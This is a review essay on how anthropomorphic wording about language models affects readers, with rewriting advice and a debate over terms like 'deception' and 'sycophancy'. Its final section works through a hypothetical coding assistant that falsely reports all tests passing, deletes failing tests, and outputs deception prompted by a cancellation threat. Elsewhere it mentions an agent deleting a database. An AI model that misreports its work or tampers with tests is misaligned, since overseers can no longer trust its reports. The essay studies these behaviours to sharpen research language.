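In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 participants watched either a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Ratings were low overall, but they were higher among participants who had seen the companion video (2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups). The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, and it appeared again nine months later in an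 experiment with 604 people.

People who had seen the companion video credited language models with more of a mind, but they trusted the output less than people who had seen the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77 out of 7). This suggests that trust is a poor measure of the belief that critics worry about, although the videos differed in content as well as wording, so the study can't isolate the effect of verbs. If anthropomorphic descriptions generally have these effects, Inie and colleagues could have found no effect on trust even if their descriptions changed what participants thought the products were.

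### Labels and metaphors

The name of a system can change how people see it even when the verbs stay the same. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence", and asked what they associated with it. People saw "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms. But the term made no significant difference to how well they thought the system would perform 13 tasks compared with a human.

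In a second experiment, 533 people read about a system that assigned work to employees or evaluated them, while 89 others read about a human manager. People trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. As with the companion video, the more human-like presentation did not increase trust. The effect also depended on the task. Of all the terms, "sophisticated statistical model" was trusted most for evaluating employees and least for assigning work.

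Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, compared the effects of those two adjectives. "Trustworthy" is arguably more anthropomorphic, since people usually trust someone's intentions but rely on a machine's performance. The choice of word did not significantly change how 478 participants assigned blame in driving scenarios or their overall acceptance of AI in cars, but answers to two of eight individual questions differed. The "trustworthy" group expected the technology to be easier to learn, a borderline result (p = 0.048), and agreed more that it cares about people's well-being. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that the second result may have occurred because they had told this group that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms".

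Surveys do find a link between human-like ideas of AI and trust. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues collected almost 12,000 metaphors for AI from people in the United States between May 2023 and August 2024, and scored them with AnthroScore. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period. Human-likeness helped predict who trusted AI and was willing to use it, as did the type of metaphor and the warmth and competence it expressed.

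This correlation could arise in several ways. People who trust a chatbot may start calling it a friend, or heavy use may lead to both the trust and the label. The researchers accounted for reported use of AI tools, but they didn't measure or vary what participants had read. The rise in human-like metaphors also coincided with the spread of chatbots that say "I" and hold conversations, so the design of chatbots could explain the rise as well as the way they are described.

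### What the null results leave open

The two main experiments make it unlikely that anthropomorphic wording has a large, immediate effect on trust or general opinions about AI. A small effect is still possible, and it could matter if millions of people read similar text. The effect of repeated exposure is harder to judge. In the 2026 experiment, 89 percent of participants had already used chatbots, and most had probably read many anthropomorphic descriptions. One more text might change little because earlier ones had already influenced them. Researchers can't tell from a single reading session whether that happened or the wording never had an effect.

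Vulnerable readers also remain largely untested. Abercrombie and colleagues worry most about children, the elderly and the isolated, but both experiments recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Inie and colleagues found no overall differences by gender, education, socio-economic status or computer knowledge. For personal trust, they did find a difference by age. Participants aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the anthropomorphic descriptions, while those over 65 strongly preferred the plain ones. This looks like noise, because the groups had only 26 and 37 people and there is no obvious reason for preferences to reverse at 66.

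A bigger gap is that neither experiment directly tested the critics' original concern, that someone who reads "the model understands" will believe that it does. Inie and colleagues measured trust and expected usefulness, and the 2026 survey measured opinions about responsibility, jobs, safety and society. Chen and colleagues asked directly about mental capacities and found an effect, but their videos differed in more than wording.

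Neither experiment used research papers as its texts or researchers as its readers. The 2026 researchers excluded anyone who had a computer science degree or had taken a course on AI. Specialists might be harder to influence. Petersen and Almor describe a study in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like after reading that "Paul waits patiently" than after reading that "UR-5" was in idle mode. They also describe a later study that did not find this effect among technology students, but the methods differed, so the students' expertise may not be the reason.

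A direct test would give researchers, students and science journalists one of two versions of an abstract. Both would report the same methods and results, but only one would say that the model "understands". Participants would then say what they thought the experiment had demonstrated and whether they expected the model to succeed on a slightly different task. If those who read "understands" expected success more often, that would be evidence of the misunderstanding that critics of these papers describe.

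## What authors are asked to rewrite, and the case for keeping the terms

Authors don't need to wait for that experiment to notice that a sentence claims more than they measured. Most of the advice on rewriting comes down to a short procedure:

1. Find the verb whose subject is the system.
2. Ask which human capacity the verb implies.
3. If it implies one, give the measured result instead, or make the person who acted the subject.

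For the second step, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* lists the capacities a verb can imply: sensing ("the model sees"), feeling ("cares about"), thinking ("figures out") and wanting ("sets its sights on"). Many verbs imply none of these. SciTechDaily describes a study by Mackiewicz and Aune of how writers use "needs" when they discuss AI. In "AI needs large amounts of data", the verb means no more than it does in "the car needs gas", so the sentence can stay.

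The third step takes the most work. Cheng and colleagues replace "struggles with X" with a statement that performance is poor in X, which is still a judgment. Since the author has the scores, a better sentence would report them and let readers decide whether they are poor, as in "The output was correct for 41 percent of questions with a double negative and 83 percent of the others" (the figures are invented).

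Naming the person matters most when something has gone wrong. The think tank Brookings, in *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, points out that responsibility looks more ambiguous when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. A passive verb doesn't solve this problem, since the plain wording in the 2026 reader experiment, "AI is being used to produce content", leaves out who is using the AI.

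### Eight categories and their replacements

*De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (Inie, Zukerman and Bender, 2026), published in First Monday, offers a long list of replacements for anthropomorphic wording. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”* (2026), the article sorts such wording from scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts into eight categories. Four match the categories in Inie's earlier trust experiment. The new ones are emotion, products of cognition, human roles, and names and pronouns. "Struggles", which had no clear place among the earlier four, now belongs under emotion.

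The table combines examples from Glessmer's summary with some from *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), a guide that two of the researchers wrote for general readers.

| Category | Wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | "speech recognition" | "automatic transcription" |
| Products of cognition | "the model shows bias" | "the model reflects bias" |
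| Emotion | "ChatGPT struggles" | None, since software has no emotions to describe |
| Communication | "answer" | "output" |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
| Human role | "tutor" | A description of the tool and its function |
| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphor | "the model consumes data" | "data is used in setting model weights" |

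These replacements vary a lot in quality. "Automatic transcription" is about as short as the original and more informative. "The students used ChatGPT" omits the original's claim that ChatGPT helped. An author who measured a benefit should report it, such as how much faster the students who used ChatGPT finished.

Bender and Inie also suggest replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output". They reason that the system produces all its text in the same probabilistic way, and that only people distinguish the desirable from the undesirable. But "undesirable output" also covers insults and leaked passwords, so for most research purposes it is less precise than "hallucination". Researchers studying citations to nonexistent articles should describe them in those words.

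They propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" as a replacement for "AI agent", meaning a language model connected to software that can book flights or make purchases. They chose it partly because they like the unpleasant acronym. The new name includes a judgment, and "unverified" could be false of a particular system. Their more general advice to name the actual system or its function works better here, because a phrase like "a language model that can run shell commands" is plain and easy to check.

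*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026), an earlier essay by the same two researchers, recommends describing what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests that the system has skills. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, replied that this seems like a small difference. It is small in conversation, but in a paper the two phrases need different evidence. A model with a high translation score may still be no good for translating contracts if checking its output takes a lawyer longer than starting again.

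Naming the person who acted becomes harder when software runs for hours without supervision. If an agent deletes a database, "the engineer deleted the database" is false. It would be accurate to write that the agent issued the command and that the engineer had allowed it to issue commands without review.

### Rules for papers

Cheng and colleagues proposed covering anthropomorphic language in the Responsible NLP Checklist, which authors fill in when they submit papers to conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They also wanted reviewers to look for such language. The checklist that ACL used in 2025 covers matters such as limitations, risks and the use of AI assistants, but not how authors describe their systems. There is no sign that ACL has adopted the proposal for reviewers either.

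Software could not have enforced such a rule reliably in 2025. *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer* (2025) reports a classifier for anthropomorphic sentences with an F1 score of 0.564. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are anthropomorphic with the share of anthropomorphic sentences that are flagged. If the two shares were equal, about 44 percent of the flags would be wrong, and the classifier would miss about 44 percent of the anthropomorphic sentences. Newer models may do better, but people also disagree about which sentences are anthropomorphic.

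The checklist could ask authors whether, and on which page, they define the mental terms they apply to a system. That would be easier to answer than a question about style. Bender and Koller asked for roughly this kind of definition in 2020 when they criticized the word "understands".

### Do the words steer research?

Ibrahim and Cheng care less about terminology than about the assumptions behind it. Researchers could avoid every anthropomorphic verb and still assume that a model should work the way a person does. Ibrahim and Cheng identify five such assumptions, one for each stage in the development and use of a language model. In the table, "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

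| Stage | Assumption | Human-like approach | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best | Reasoning in written steps | Reasoning in internal states |
| Alignment | Models should reason about human values | Training on human preferences | Detailed specifications for each role |
| Evaluation | Tests for people suit models | Standardized exams | Tests of weaknesses specific to models |
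| Explaining behavior | Human-like outputs show human-like intentions | Studying "deception" and "sycophancy" | Treating outputs as simulation |
| Use | Using a model is like talking to a person | Chat windows | Structured input forms |

Part of the training assumption is that reasoning should happen in human language. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user adds an instruction such as "Think step by step", and the model writes out steps before its final answer. This improves results on complex problems. Ibrahim and Cheng attribute the improvement to the instruction making the output resemble training texts in which people explain their solutions, since those solutions tend to be correct. On this account, the written steps can help even if nothing in the model resembles human thought.

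Ibrahim and Cheng cite an alternative built by Hao and colleagues (2025). At each step, an ordinary language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, converts it into a word or part of a word, and uses that as its next input. Hao and colleagues skip the conversion and use the last hidden state as the next input, so the intermediate steps never become words.

This shows that reasoning in language is optional, but not that the word "reasoning" stopped anyone from trying something else. Researchers also have good practical reasons to prefer written steps, since people can read them and look for errors. Ibrahim and Cheng also mention the success of training on problems whose answers a program can check. But DeepSeek-R1, one of the models they cite, still writes long solutions in ordinary language, so its success is at least as much evidence for the human-like approach.

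The term "chain-of-thought" can still mislead. Freire and colleagues cite Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that it is a "wishful" analogy that creates false confidence in what a model can do. They prefer "computations" to "reasoning" because it reminds readers that the process is mechanical. But everything a computer does is computation, so "intermediate text" would be more informative.

The assumption about intentions affects how researchers explain failures. "Sycophancy" means output that flatters users or agrees with them too much. Ibrahim and Cheng point out that "too much" depends on what the user wants. Echoing a user's ideas is harmful if it hides a flaw in a business plan, but Li and colleagues (2025) used the same tendency to help people clarify their thinking. Researchers who see sycophancy as a character flaw may choose a remedy that would suit a person, such as a prompt that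 encourages independence.

Ibrahim and Cheng warn that the term "deception" may lead researchers to infer an intention to deceive from the output alone, and to treat behavior in one experimental set-up as a lasting trait of the model. Ibrahim and Cheng prefer to describe the behavior as "role-play", a term Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023, meaning that the model produces the text a certain character would produce in that context. This description directs attention to the training data and the effects of later training.

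But researchers can examine training data whichever word they use. "Role-play" is also a metaphor from human life, as Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge. Someone who loses money because of a false output is harmed whether or not the model was playing a character. The argument about intentions is therefore a better reason to design experiments more carefully than to prefer one metaphor over another.

### The case for keeping the terms

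Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use both anthropomorphic and other approaches. They say anthropomorphic thinking helps people understand a complicated system intuitively, and that it contributed to chain-of-thought prompting and to instruction tuning, which trains models on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Familiar words may also help researchers discuss ethics and policy with people outside the field. Some anthropomorphic thinking may be unavoidable, because developers train these models on human writing. Shardlow and colleagues also reject a ban.

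A more principled defense draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. He argued that people can reasonably treat something as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behavior well. For example, a chess computer's opponent will predict its moves far better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its circuits. By this standard, "the model believes the file exists" is acceptable if it helps readers correctly predict that the model will output a command to open the file. "Struggles" is harder to defend, because it usually doesn't help readers predict anything beyond the low score that prompted it.

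Researchers can also give a familiar word an operational definition, which states what they must observe before using the word. Jones and Bergen (2026), quoted by Ibrahim and Cheng, define strategic deception as models "deceiving selectively based on incentives or instructions". This leaves "deceiving" itself undefined. In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They argue that this doesn't require a system to literally have beliefs or goals, because the pattern of behavior is what matters for safety.

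Even when a paper defines a term narrowly, readers bring the everyday meaning with them. In an abstract reposted in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that terms such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent" combine a narrow technical definition with broader human associations, which they call "strategic polysemy". A definition in the body of the paper won't help someone who reads only the title and abstract, so authors who rely on one should put it in the abstract.

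A dispute in August 2026 shows how hard it is to avoid such words altogether. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as the rise and fall of "secret AI civilizations". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". Yet Seth also wrote that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". His phrase summarizes actions that investigators could list, while "civilizations" suggests a shared culture, which would need separate evidence.

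### Rewriting "the model deceived the user"

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to run 40 tests. Three fail, but the output is "All 40 tests pass", and she releases the program. "The model deceived the user" combines at least three claims about this case:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The output was false | The test log lists three failures | The log belongs to an older version of the program |
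| The system had the correct answer | The log was in the model's input, and asking "Which tests failed?" produces the right three names | The same question produces wrong names |
| The user came to believe the output | She said afterwards that she thought all the tests had passed | She had read the log herself |

Each claim also suggests a different repair. If the log never reached the model, the developers should fix the connection. If it did reach the model, they could display the log beside every summary, so users don't have to rely on the summary.

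But all three claims could be true by accident. Most summaries of test runs in the training data may report success, and the model may have reproduced the usual phrase. "Deceived" adds that the false output depended in some way on its effect on the user. Bender and Inie similarly object to "lied" because it implies an intention to communicate. To test for this dependence, researchers could run the task 100 times with a prompt saying the project will be cancelled if any test fails, and 100 times without that sentence. If the output falsely reports success 30 times with the threat and twice without it, the false reports depend on the incentive, which is what Jones and Bergen's definition requires.

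The rewritten version is much longer and may lose a useful warning. "Deceived" leads readers to expect related behavior, for example that an assistant which can no longer misreport the tests might delete the failing ones. Three claims about a single conversation give no reason to expect that. An author who has found such a pattern across many tasks should report it as a further result, and can then reasonably define "deception" as a short name for it. An author with only the experiment above could write a sentence that fits easily in an abstract: "When the prompt threatened cancellation, 30 of 100 outputs falsely reported that all tests had passed, compared with 2 of 100 without the threat."
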